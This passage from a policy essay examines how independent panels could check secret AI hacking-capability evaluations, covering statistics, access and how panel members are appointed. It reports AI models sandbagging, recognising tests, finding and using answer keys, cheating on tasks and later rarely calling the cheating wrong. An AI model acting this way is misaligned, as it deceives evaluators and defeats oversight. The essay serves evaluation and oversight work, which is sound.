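Multiple-choice and short-answer tests are easy to repeat, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that they capture little of how people misuse a model, which is by trying something, failing and asking again. An uplift trial comes closer. Some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. These trials are slow and often small. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists one on planning biological threats that had 100 participants in groups of 25 and found no significant effect. Trials that small usually detect only large effects, so a panel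 should not accept such a result as proof of safety.

Even with good tasks, it is uncertain how well a test score predicts harm in the world. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that real attacks have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure. The panel can give an expert opinion on whether the tasks are relevant, but it can't calculate the answer.

### Whether the testers tried hard enough

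To judge elicitation, the panel needs the prompts, the tools the model could use, the limits on time and computing, the number of tries, and a log of how the score changed as the testers improved their setup. If the score was still rising when they stopped, a score of 60% is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Limits on an agent's budget and tools can greatly affect its score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which hacking agents improved steadily with each tenfold increase in the amount of text they could process. It also cites studies in which supplying a missing tool often raised scores by more than 10%. The panel should therefore compare the testers' budget with that of the attacker in the threat model, since a foreign intelligence service could spend far more on one target than a testing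 agency spends on one task.

Refusals also lower scores, because the grading software usually counts them as failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three ways to get closer to a model's full ability: testing a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse, giving the model tools, and making small changes to its internal workings. Usually only the developer can supply a helpful-only version, and changing the model's internal workings requires access to them.

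Secrecy can make elicitation worse. An isolated, classified network stops a model from looking up answers online, but it also removes the search engines and software libraries that a real attacker would have.

### Whether the model knew it was being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the published evidence. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In a separate evaluation, only about 9% of transcripts showed a Claude model saying that it might be in a test. The figures come from different tests, but they suggest that a panel reading transcripts would miss many cases in which a model recognizes a test.

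The danger in a hacking test is that a model that recognizes the test might sandbag, or deliberately do badly. Recognition alone does no harm. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer some physics questions wrongly because a high score would bring a penalty.

Running the same test more often would not reveal the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

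*ED* = *P*ₜ − *P*ᵈ

where *P*ₜ is how often the model shows some behavior in test-like settings and *P*ᵈ is how often it does so in ordinary use. They then imagine two models. One shows the behavior every time in tests and never in ordinary use, so its differential is 1. The other shows it half the time everywhere, so its differential is 0. Averaged over an equal mix of both settings, each model scores 50%, and nobody could tell them apart from the average.

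The panel would need to run matched pairs of tasks, with one version that looks like an exam and another that looks like ordinary work. A large gap between the two scores would be a warning that the model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. Some hacking tasks have no convincing ordinary version, and the panel would have to admit that it couldn't check for this difference on those tasks.

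### Whether the answers had leaked

Keeping tasks secret makes it less likely that the model has trained on them but doesn't rule it out. Testers often adapt public puzzles, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can record the questions. The panel needs to know where each task came from, who has seen it and where earlier models were tested on it. It could also rewrite some tasks, changing the names and details but not the difficulty. A much lower score on the rewritten tasks would suggest the model had memorized the originals.

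A model can also find the answer key during a test. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the key and used it.

Leaks raise scores, so they can't explain why the model in the example scored below the threshold. They matter more when a model scores above it, because a false alarm could delay a useful product.

### Whether the scoring was right

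The panel needs the full transcripts, the grading code and the written rules for what counts as success. Scoring errors can make results too high or too low, and recent work has found many of both.

Staff at the US government's AI testing center searched its old transcripts for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that in an internal test on known software flaws, at least 4.8% of transcripts contained a success the model achieved by cheating. Some models had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Whether a crash should count as a success depends partly on the threat, since it might be enough for an attacker who wants to shut down a hospital's computers.

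Faulty tests can also make AI agents look less capable than they are. Kirgis and colleagues examined a customer-service test on which 13 agents had done poorly and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, including contradictory rules, ambiguous instructions and wrong answer keys. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was likely because they started their search with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, but they also checked the faults by hand. A panel could use one of their warning signs, which is that a task is probably broken if better models fail it more often than weaker ones.

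A scoring rule can greatly change the result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three reliable. The public could see the problem because METR published all three estimates, whereas a secret report might have included only one.

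The panel can't just ask the model whether it cheated. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that every model it checked for cheating in hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The institute reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result.

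### Whether the statistics support the claim

The model in the invented example scored 60%, but another 300 tasks of the same kind might have given a somewhat different score. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks. The square root gives the standard error, which is the typical amount the score would vary from one set of tasks to another. The multiple 1.96 covers 95% of a bell curve. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 300, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 54.5% to 65.5%.

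The 65% threshold falls just inside the interval. The agency can correctly say that the model scored below the threshold, but it can't confidently rule out that the model would solve 65% of such tasks. If the score stayed at 60%, the agency would need about 370 tasks to rule that out.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The formula gives a suitable interval for the wider range, but one that is too wide for the fixed set, where the only uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again. An agency worried about real attacks presumably cares about the wider range, but it has to assume its 300 tasks are a fair sample of that range.

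Grading errors need a separate check. Suppose that 5% of the transcripts have the wrong grade. The chance that a random sample of *k* transcripts contains at least one of them is about:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

Each transcript has a 95% chance of being correctly graded, so the chance that all 59 in a sample are correct is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or just under 5%. A sample of 59 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. (The formula assumes a very large pool. With exactly 15 bad transcripts among 300, the chance is nearer 97%.)

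A 5% error rate is worth looking for in this case. If all 15 errors were successes that the software had marked as failures, the true result would be 195 out of 300, or exactly 65%. A panel worried about that kind of mistake could concentrate on the 120 recorded failures, where a sample of 23 would have at least a 95% chance of including one of the 15.

Finding an error doesn't show how common errors are. One error in a sample of 59 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 9%, so the panel would have to read a larger sample. The method also relies on reviewers recognizing mistakes.

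Neither formula can detect badly chosen tasks or weak elicitation, because both start from the recorded results. A test of 300 irrelevant tasks gives the same confidence interval as a test of 300 excellent ones with the same results. If the model lacked a tool it needed, the transcript may show a failure that the software graded correctly.

### Whether someone moved the threshold

The seemingly minor choice between a two-sided and a one-sided limit can reverse the verdict in the example. If the agency asks only whether the true rate is below 65%, it can reasonably use a one-sided limit, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645. The upper limit is then about 64.7%, and the model passes. Both methods are respectable, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the score can get the verdict they prefer.

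The panel needs a record, dated before the test, of the threshold and the statistical method. The record should also specify how many tries the model gets, how the testers will treat cheating and when they may discard a broken task. With that record, the panel could catch a change of rules even if everyone involved believed they were being fair. Nobody outside the American program can check it this way, because its threshold is classified.

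### Three levels of access

How many of these checks a panel could complete depends on what it may see and do.

| Check | Reading the report | Inspecting transcripts and code | Rerunning tests with the panel's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of tasks | Only as far as the report describes them | Good, if the panel also gets the threat model | Best, since the panel can fill gaps |
| Elicitation | Relies on the testers' account | Can reveal refusals, broken tools and tight limits | Can show that a better setup raises the score |
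| Recognition of the test | Little | Some signs in the model's written reasoning | Can compare matched pairs |
| Leaked answers | Little | Can reveal lookups during the test | New tasks avoid most leaks |
| Scoring | Little | Good | Good, for the new tasks |
| Statistics | Good, if the report gives the counts | Good | Adds a second estimate |
| Fixed threshold | Only with a dated record | Only with a dated record | No extra help |

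The panel would probably learn the most for its effort by inspecting transcripts and code. Researchers found most of the scoring faults they reported in 2025 and 2026 by reading transcripts, and the panel can read them without the developer's help if the agency has kept them. But only a rerun can properly test elicitation, which may be the most likely source of false reassurance.

Developers have let outsiders rerun evaluations before. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. OpenAI kept the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, but METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's review.

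Audits with deeper access cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit lasting weeks to a few months, and $1 million or more for one that lasts months and reproduces some of the company's own tests. The limited audit can't detect differences between a company's documents and what its staff did. The longer one would also check that the audited model is the one the company releases, since a review of the wrong version would be useless.

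Even a panel that reran every task would have examined only the test. The most embarrassing fault in Clipper lay outside the SKIPJACK cipher, which reviewers had vouched for. Similarly, a sound hacking benchmark does not show whether a released product's filters work.

### Partial substitutes for access

A neutral body could hold the test data and run the models itself. NIST (2026) launched such a program, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them in an isolated environment on unpublished data. It plans to post the scores with measures of uncertainty. Central testing makes leaks less likely and gives every model the same grader. The program began with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), so it doesn't yet test for dangerous capabilities. NIST intends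 to make it secure enough for sensitive unclassified data, but it still couldn't use a classified benchmark. Outsiders would also have to trust NIST's judgment that the tasks were good.

Before the test, testers could publish a cryptographic hash of the files containing the tasks and the threshold, so that they could later prove they hadn't changed either. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. After the test, the testers would show the panel the files, and the panel would recalculate the hash to check for a match.

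The testers would have to add a long random string to each file before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who suspected that a file contained only a threshold could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The testers would also have to publish a single commitment for each test, because someone who published ten could later reveal the most convenient one. A matching hash shows only that the files are the same, not that the tasks are good.

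Harmless stand-in tasks would let outsiders see everything, including the transcripts, but it is difficult to choose tasks that are hard for the same reasons as the dangerous ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes describing each task as a list of numbers for features such as the kinds of thinking it requires, then calculating how similar two tasks are. The method is only a sketch so far. A cleared panel could check the stand-ins more directly by giving several models both the secret tasks and the public ones. If the scores rose and fell together, outsiders could use the public tasks to test later models for as long as that relationship held.

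Hardware can also protect both sides' secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes trials in which Anthropic and the UK institute kept each side's material protected during evaluations by using secure hardware enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor. These trials have involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

### What a panel could do in 30 days

JASON's members spend about six weeks on a summer study, and the first Academies study of the test ban took 25 months. The American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a new AI model, and the agency's own testers need most of that time.

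A panel could do some of its work before the model arrives. It could review the threat model and the tasks, inspect the grading code and record the threshold. The statistics would take a day. Reading 59 transcripts would also be manageable. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that many transcripts from the institute's tests contain the equivalent of dozens of pages. At 30 pages each, 59 transcripts would come to about 1,800 pages, or 360 for each of five reviewers.

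A panel could not read every transcript from an evaluation. CAISI, the American testing center, had too many transcripts to review by hand, so it used AI models to search them, as it explains in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. A panel could do the same if it also had people read a sample of the transcripts, including some in which the AI had found nothing wrong, and compared their judgments with the AI's.

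A panel that first met when the model arrived would probably not have time to write many new tasks, improve the elicitation substantially or run an uplift trial. The agency would most need outside help with these checks, because they address the two problems that the statistics can't detect.

A standing panel could avoid part of this problem by certifying the test method in advance, then spot-checking the results for each model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) supports a similar idea, arguing that benchmarks stop being useful faster than people replace them and that someone independent should keep renewing the tests. The panel would spend months on the tasks and elicitation procedure. For each model, it would then read a random sample of transcripts, check for departures from the approved method and run a few tasks that neither the developer nor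 the agency had seen.

The certificate could go out of date quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. An earlier forecast by the same team, using data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The paper roughly estimates 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, and the model had nearly reached the test's upper limit. A two-year certificate for that test would have long outlasted the test's usefulness.

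*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that lapse when the conditions behind them change. For a hacking benchmark, the panel could name those conditions in advance, such as any model scoring above 90%, a new technique substantially raising an old model's score, or reviewers finding a kind of cheating that the grader can't catch. JASON's 2006 verdict on plutonium pits is still useful 20 years later because pits age slowly, but a verdict on an AI test may need to expire within months.

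The panel would also have few settled standards to certify against. NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for building evaluations, which NIST published that August. A third draft, on measuring uplift, is open for comment until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, omits tests of AI agents and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, two of the things a hacking evaluation most needs. The panel would have to write some of its own rules and revise them as it learned.

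Once a procedure is certified, testers may keep following it after it has stopped working. Time pressure makes this more likely, and the British institute has warned that faster releases may leave outside evaluators too little time for careful checking. If the 30 days run out before the panel finishes, it should list which checks it completed and which it did not. "The grading was sound, but we could not test the elicitation" would be more useful than a general statement that the evaluation seemed reasonable.

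## Who would appoint an AI panel, and what it could say in public

If a panel runs out of time, the public will learn which checks it left unfinished only if its members feel free to list them and someone is required to publish the list. Both conditions depend on who appoints and pays the members and who controls the report. Two American proposals from the autumn of 2026 and a new European panel handle these questions quite differently.

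### Federally funded centers as assessors

In October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists that the Pentagon have federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) test models against the NSA's classified benchmark. Liu suggested four, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so an AI company couldn't become an important customer.

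The full memo, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), sets out the steps. A developer volunteers a model and gives one of the centers access to it. The center runs the benchmark in an isolated environment, keeps the logs and the code, and sends the government a classified report. For each standard, the center must report that the model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined". The NSA's director then decides whether to call the model a covered frontier model.

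The third option is valuable because testers who can only pass or fail a model may count weak evidence as a pass. Keeping the logs would also let later reviewers check the work.

Liu expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, costing $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. That works out to roughly $700,000 to $3.3 million per evaluation after the first year. The work would need 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Pentagon buy from such centers each year.

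The plan gives the centers little say over the benchmark, because the agencies would still write the tasks and set the threshold. A center could correct a model's score but would have no clear duty to report that the tasks measured the wrong skill. The centers would also be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Pentagon sponsors all four, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center, whose Maryland branch hosted the SKIPJACK reviewers. Liu concedes that the centers are not perfectly insulated but argues they would be much better than an agency that applies its own standard. That is true, but an outsider who distrusts the NSA would have little reason to trust a classified report from its own contractor.

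A center with another sponsor might criticize the NSA more freely. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposed a new federally funded research and development center under the Commerce Department. That center would still need the NSA's permission to see the benchmark.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh addressed a different problem, which is that AI companies choose their own auditors. They proposed a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to those companies. An auditor would then have less reason to please a company, because the company could not hire a friendlier one next time.

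Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and it overlooked signs of fraud. Charities have paid for some independent AI assessments, but their support is unpredictable.

Voluntary fees would leave the clearinghouse with a weaker version of the same problem, since companies that disliked its auditors could stop paying. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and they want private auditors, under federal supervision, to do work that an independent agency might once have done. One of those decisions, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to fire the members of a regulatory commission. A president who controlled the clearinghouse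 could still influence which auditors it accredited. Drawing auditors by lot from the accredited list would limit the effect of that influence.

*Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit* (2026), from the software vendor Airia, describes a similar proposal in Congress, a bipartisan House draft that would bring private verification organizations into federal law. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, which campaigns for the idea, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also moved toward it. These plans concern what companies claim about their models. An auditor would still need a security clearance to check the NSA's tests.

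### The European panel

The European Union's AI Act already provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that every EU country and four close neighbors must each have between one and three members. The one-member minimums reserve about half the seats by nationality, and at most 12 members can come from other countries. The quotas may exclude some of the best candidates, but they give each country a reason to take the panel seriously.

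Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* also reports that panel members may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI models during their terms, and that the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

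That deadline is the panel's most unusual power, because an American agency can ignore a JASON report, whereas the AI Office has to consider an alert promptly, even if it decides to do nothing. The Commission can also request information from a company on the panel's behalf and appoint members to evaluate a model. But members must protect trade secrets, and European law doesn't give them access to an American classified benchmark.

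It is too early to judge the panel's work, because it held only its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is one of five members with present or past ties to one University of Cambridge research center, so even a panel with national quotas can draw heavily on one group of researchers.

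### A privacy board as a model

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for an AI version of JASON, in which cleared scientists choose one another. The nearest proposal, in an article that Brewminate reposted, would use the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model for supervising the government's secret uses of AI. The article does not cover secret tests of AI models, but the board still shows how a cleared panel can speak in public.

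The president nominates the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. They can read classified records, and no party may hold more than three seats. In January 2014 the board reported on the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three members concluded that the program lacked a sound legal basis and should end, and the other two published their disagreement. Readers could compare the reasoning of two groups who had seen the same secrets, which they could not do in 1980 with the panels on the Vela flash. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015.

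| | Who appoints | Who pays | What members may see | What they may publish | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC assessors (proposed) | The Pentagon picks a center, which picks its staff | The Pentagon | The model and the classified benchmark | They send a classified report to the government | The NSA's director makes the decision but need not agree |
| Clearinghouse (proposed) | A federal body accredits and assigns auditors | Companies that opt in | Company models and evidence | Accreditation rules would presumably settle this | Probably nobody, unless Congress requires it |
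| EU scientific panel | The Commission, with a role for member states | The EU, with possible fees from national authorities | Information the Commission gets from companies | Advice, without confidential material | The AI Office, within two weeks of an alert |
| US privacy board | The president and Senate | Congress | Classified records | Reports, without classified material | Nobody, though the board tells Congress when agencies override its advice |

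### Officials who borrow a panel's prestige

In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel argued that when advice is private, officials can use the prestige of eminent advisers while hiding what the advisers told them. If the public hears that experts have studied a project and then sees the project go ahead, most people will assume that the experts approved of it.

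One of their main examples was the supersonic transport, a passenger jet that Boeing was developing with federal money. In 1969 Richard Garwin, who joined the Vela panel ten years later, led a review of it for the White House. Garwin's panel recommended that the government stop paying for the prototypes. President Nixon continued the program anyway, and his administration kept the report secret.

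Garwin testified against the aircraft in 1970 without revealing the report. He told Congress that one plane taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets. Congress cut off the money in March 1971. The administration released the report that August, after a lawsuit.

A member of an AI panel could not easily speak at an open hearing as Garwin did. The review of the jet was confidential, but anyone could study aircraft noise. A member who publicly explained the faults of a classified benchmark might be committing a crime.

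Defenders answer that private advice, like JASON's, lets officials ask harder questions. One rule could protect candid advice and still prevent officials from misusing it. The sponsor could keep a report private unless an official publicly cited the review to defend the sponsor's decision, in which case the panel could publish its verdict. Officials could still hint that "outside experts" agreed with them, so someone outside the agency would have to enforce the rule.

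### Panels chosen to reach a result

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let teams of outsiders read secret intelligence on the Soviet Union and write estimates to compete with the agency's own, an exercise that became known as Team B. The most influential team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. The team acknowledged in its report that the organizers had picked members known for taking a darker view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts. It concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions, and its findings soon leaked to the press.

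Much of the group's report turned out to be wrong. It projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the real number. The group also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that the Soviets might therefore have deployed one already. No intelligence could have disproved the claims of a group that reasoned this way. A panel convinced that every AI model hides its abilities could make the same mistake by treating a low test score as evidence of hiding.

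Supporters of the exercise were right that intelligence analysts can share blind spots, and analysts had underestimated the Soviet missile buildup in the 1960s. But no group with the opposite expectations got the same assignment. An AI panel could use the method more fairly by giving two teams the same transcripts. One team would look for reasons the model might be more dangerous than its score suggests, and the other for reasons it might be less dangerous. Publishing both conclusions would help readers see how much the verdict depended on who was chosen. Using two teams would also roughly double the expert time needed.

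A sponsor can also influence fair-minded members by choosing what they hear, which was Michael Osterholm's complaint about the flu meeting. Letting the panel choose its own members does not prevent this. The panel would also need the right to call its own witnesses, request files, and say publicly when an agency refuses.

The government's current choice of outside advisers shows how much appointments matter. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first 13 members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google co-founder Sergey Brin (The White House, 2026, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*). AIP, a federation of physics societies,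 counted one university scientist among them, the physicist John Martinis, and called this a striking departure from earlier councils. Company leaders know a great deal about AI, but several on this council would be advising the government on how strictly to control their own products.

### Company ties, citizenship and clearances

A panel that excluded everyone with an industry connection would be hard to fill. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that most American experts in AI security work outside the government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers, while the government's teams are small and overextended. Some university researchers also depend on companies for money or access to models.

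The European rule is a reasonable compromise because it bars companies' current employees and contractors but admits former ones. An American panel could also ban members from owning shares in AI companies and require them to withdraw from reviews of a recent employer. These rules would make recruitment harder, since some researchers own stock worth far more than any panel could pay them. They also wouldn't address the subtler conflict of interest that arises when a member hopes to work for one of the companies later. Banning members from taking such jobs for a year or two after they leave the panel would help, but it would deter still more candidates.

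Citizenship is a harder problem. The government can, in rare cases, give a foreigner limited access to material up to the Secret level, but that would not cover a Top Secret benchmark. A panel could divide the work so that foreign members reviewed the statistical plan, the scoring rules, the elicitation method and any harmless stand-in tasks, while cleared members checked that the secret test followed the same method. The published verdict would have to state which members had seen which evidence, because otherwise the foreign members would appear to endorse something they had not examined.

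Officials can also remove a troublesome member by withdrawing their clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in June 1954, a day before it was due to expire. He had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicizing intelligence.

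Agencies need to be able to revoke the clearance of someone who is careless or compromised, so a panel can't ask for permanent clearances. It could ask that the agency explain any revocation in writing to the chair and to Congress, and that the departing member's drafts stay in the record. The public report could then state that a member had lost access before the vote. These steps would not restore the clearance, but they would make it difficult to remove a member quietly.

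Even a well-chosen American panel might not persuade people abroad. A French or Indian official has little reason to rely on scientists whom the United States government has vetted, paid and sworn to secrecy, and adding a few British members would not help much.

Separate panels might work better than a joint one. European experts could test a commercial model under their own law while a cleared American panel checked the NSA's evaluation of it. The panels would have different evidence, and neither would need access to the other's secrets. If both found a serious hacking risk without exchanging drafts, their agreement would be more convincing than a joint report. If they disagreed, readers would need to know whether the cause was the classified evidence or a different view of acceptable risk.

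### How secure appointed members are

On 24 April 2026, the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. They had staggered six-year terms, designed to prevent a complete turnover. Only Congress can abolish the board, which it founded in 1950, but the White House was able to remove every member by email, without explanation.

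Two details in Scientific American's account are especially relevant to a panel that reviews secrets. The board was due to release a report about the United States losing scientific ground to China. Members also said that White House budget officials had already told the foundation's leaders not to share spending plans with the board, although approving the budget was one of its legal duties. If they are right, the board was being denied information it needed even before it lost its members.

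The White House replied that the powers Congress gave the National Science Foundation's board might need updating, and that the foundation's work was continuing (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation*). A president may well have a fair complaint about an old board's powers, but could take it to Congress without first firing all its members.

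The dismissals were part of a wider change. NPR (2026) reported that the administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 of roughly 1,000 federal advisory committees. In 2025 the administration also fired all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines. In January of that year it dismissed the privacy board's three Democratic members, which left the board without a quorum. Most committees have survived, and some that closed may have done little. But the privacy board was the closest American example of a cleared panel that reports to the public, and its members' six-year terms did not prevent the dismissals.

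Fixed terms therefore offer little protection unless the law also restricts removal, and *Slaughter* makes such restrictions less certain to survive in court. On the European panel, a member with a renewable two-year term may hesitate to criticize the Commission in the second year. A single term of five or six years would be better, although members would leave just as they had learned the work.

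Letting the panel choose its own members would keep a president from firing them but not from ending the panel's contract, as JASON found in 2002 and 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) observed that demand for such independent evaluations is limited. An AI panel would be safer with several sponsors, or with several years of funding approved by Congress. Someone would also need to choose its first members. The National Academies could do that and then let the panel fill its own vacancies, though the panel might become insular.

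### The wording of a public verdict

A useful verdict on a secret test could be very short. For the invented hacking test with 300 tasks, it might read:

> The panel judges it likely (55% to 80%) that the model is below the agency's threshold. Members read 59 transcripts and found no grading errors. They did not test whether better tools would raise the score. The agency removed one paragraph from this statement, but the conclusion does not depend on that paragraph. Two of the nine members disagree with the conclusion because the tasks omit an important kind of attack. This verdict expires in six months, or sooner if the testing method changes.

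The statement reveals no task, score or threshold. The percentages come from a scale that American intelligence agencies use, on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Readers of the Vela panel's verdict had no such scale, and the panel's members later gave "probably not" very different meanings. The numbers would still be judgments, and a panel with little evidence should use a wide range or decline to give one.

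The sentence about the removed paragraph follows the terms of METR's November review of Anthropic. Without it, readers couldn't tell a harmless deletion from one that changed the meaning. If the agency blocked the whole verdict, the panel should at least be able to announce that it had finished its work and that the agency would not let it report.

Security review could delay even a statement this short. The first test ban study spent about 18 months in review, and a verdict on an AI model would be useless after that long. An agency could reduce the delay by approving the form of the statement before the test began. Its security officers would then need to check only the new details, perhaps within a few days.

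Dissenters should be able to publish how many they are and why they disagree. This would help counter a one-sided panel if it had at least one skeptic. But a company could quote the minority to excuse a release, and members might have to describe an objection so vaguely that it sounded weak. Requiring unanimity would be worse, since members would probably settle on wording that each could interpret differently.

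### What Congress and later readers could check

Under any of these arrangements, the panel could also send its full classified report to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence and defense. Members could compare the report with the public verdict and ask why an agency had ignored a warning. The committees would still have the report if the president later dismissed the panel.

The June letter from Senator Budd's office suggests that even some lawmakers in the president's party want to know more about the tests. But legislators can leak a report or use it selectively, and committees led by a president's allies may not want to ask awkward questions.

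Outsiders eventually need the evidence itself. Under the American rules, an official who classifies information is supposed to set a date or event for its release. For a hacking task, the event could be a fix for the software flaw that the task exploits. SKIPJACK became public after five years, but a task about enhancing a pathogen could remain dangerous for decades, so releasing it on that schedule would be far too risky.

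Freedom of Information Act requests are a poor substitute for a release date. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records about its AI testing framework in September 2026, but that the records revealed very little.

| Remedy | Objection it best answers | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
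| Members choose their successors | The sponsor picks people who will agree with it | The group may become narrow, and the sponsor can stop paying |
| Long single terms, with limits on removal | Officials fire members over unwelcome advice | Weak members stay too, and courts may strike down the limits |
| A duty to publish a verdict, with its confidence and limits | Officials borrow the panel's prestige and hide its advice | Sponsors may ask easier questions, or none |
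| Published dissents | The panel looks more united than it is | Secrecy may weaken the reasons, and companies can quote the minority |
| Full reports to Congress | Advice disappears when members lose their seats or clearances | Leaks and partisan use |
| Dated declassification | Foreigners and other outsiders can't check the evidence | It comes after the decision, and some material must stay secret |

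An agency or company could adopt some of these remedies without Congress by signing a contract that lets a panel choose its own members, publish a verdict in an agreed form and print dissents. Congress would have to pass a law to limit the removal of panel members or to require agencies to respond to the panel. The sponsor would have to sign the contract before the panel saw any results, because one that already knew the verdict was unfavorable would have a strong reason to refuse.
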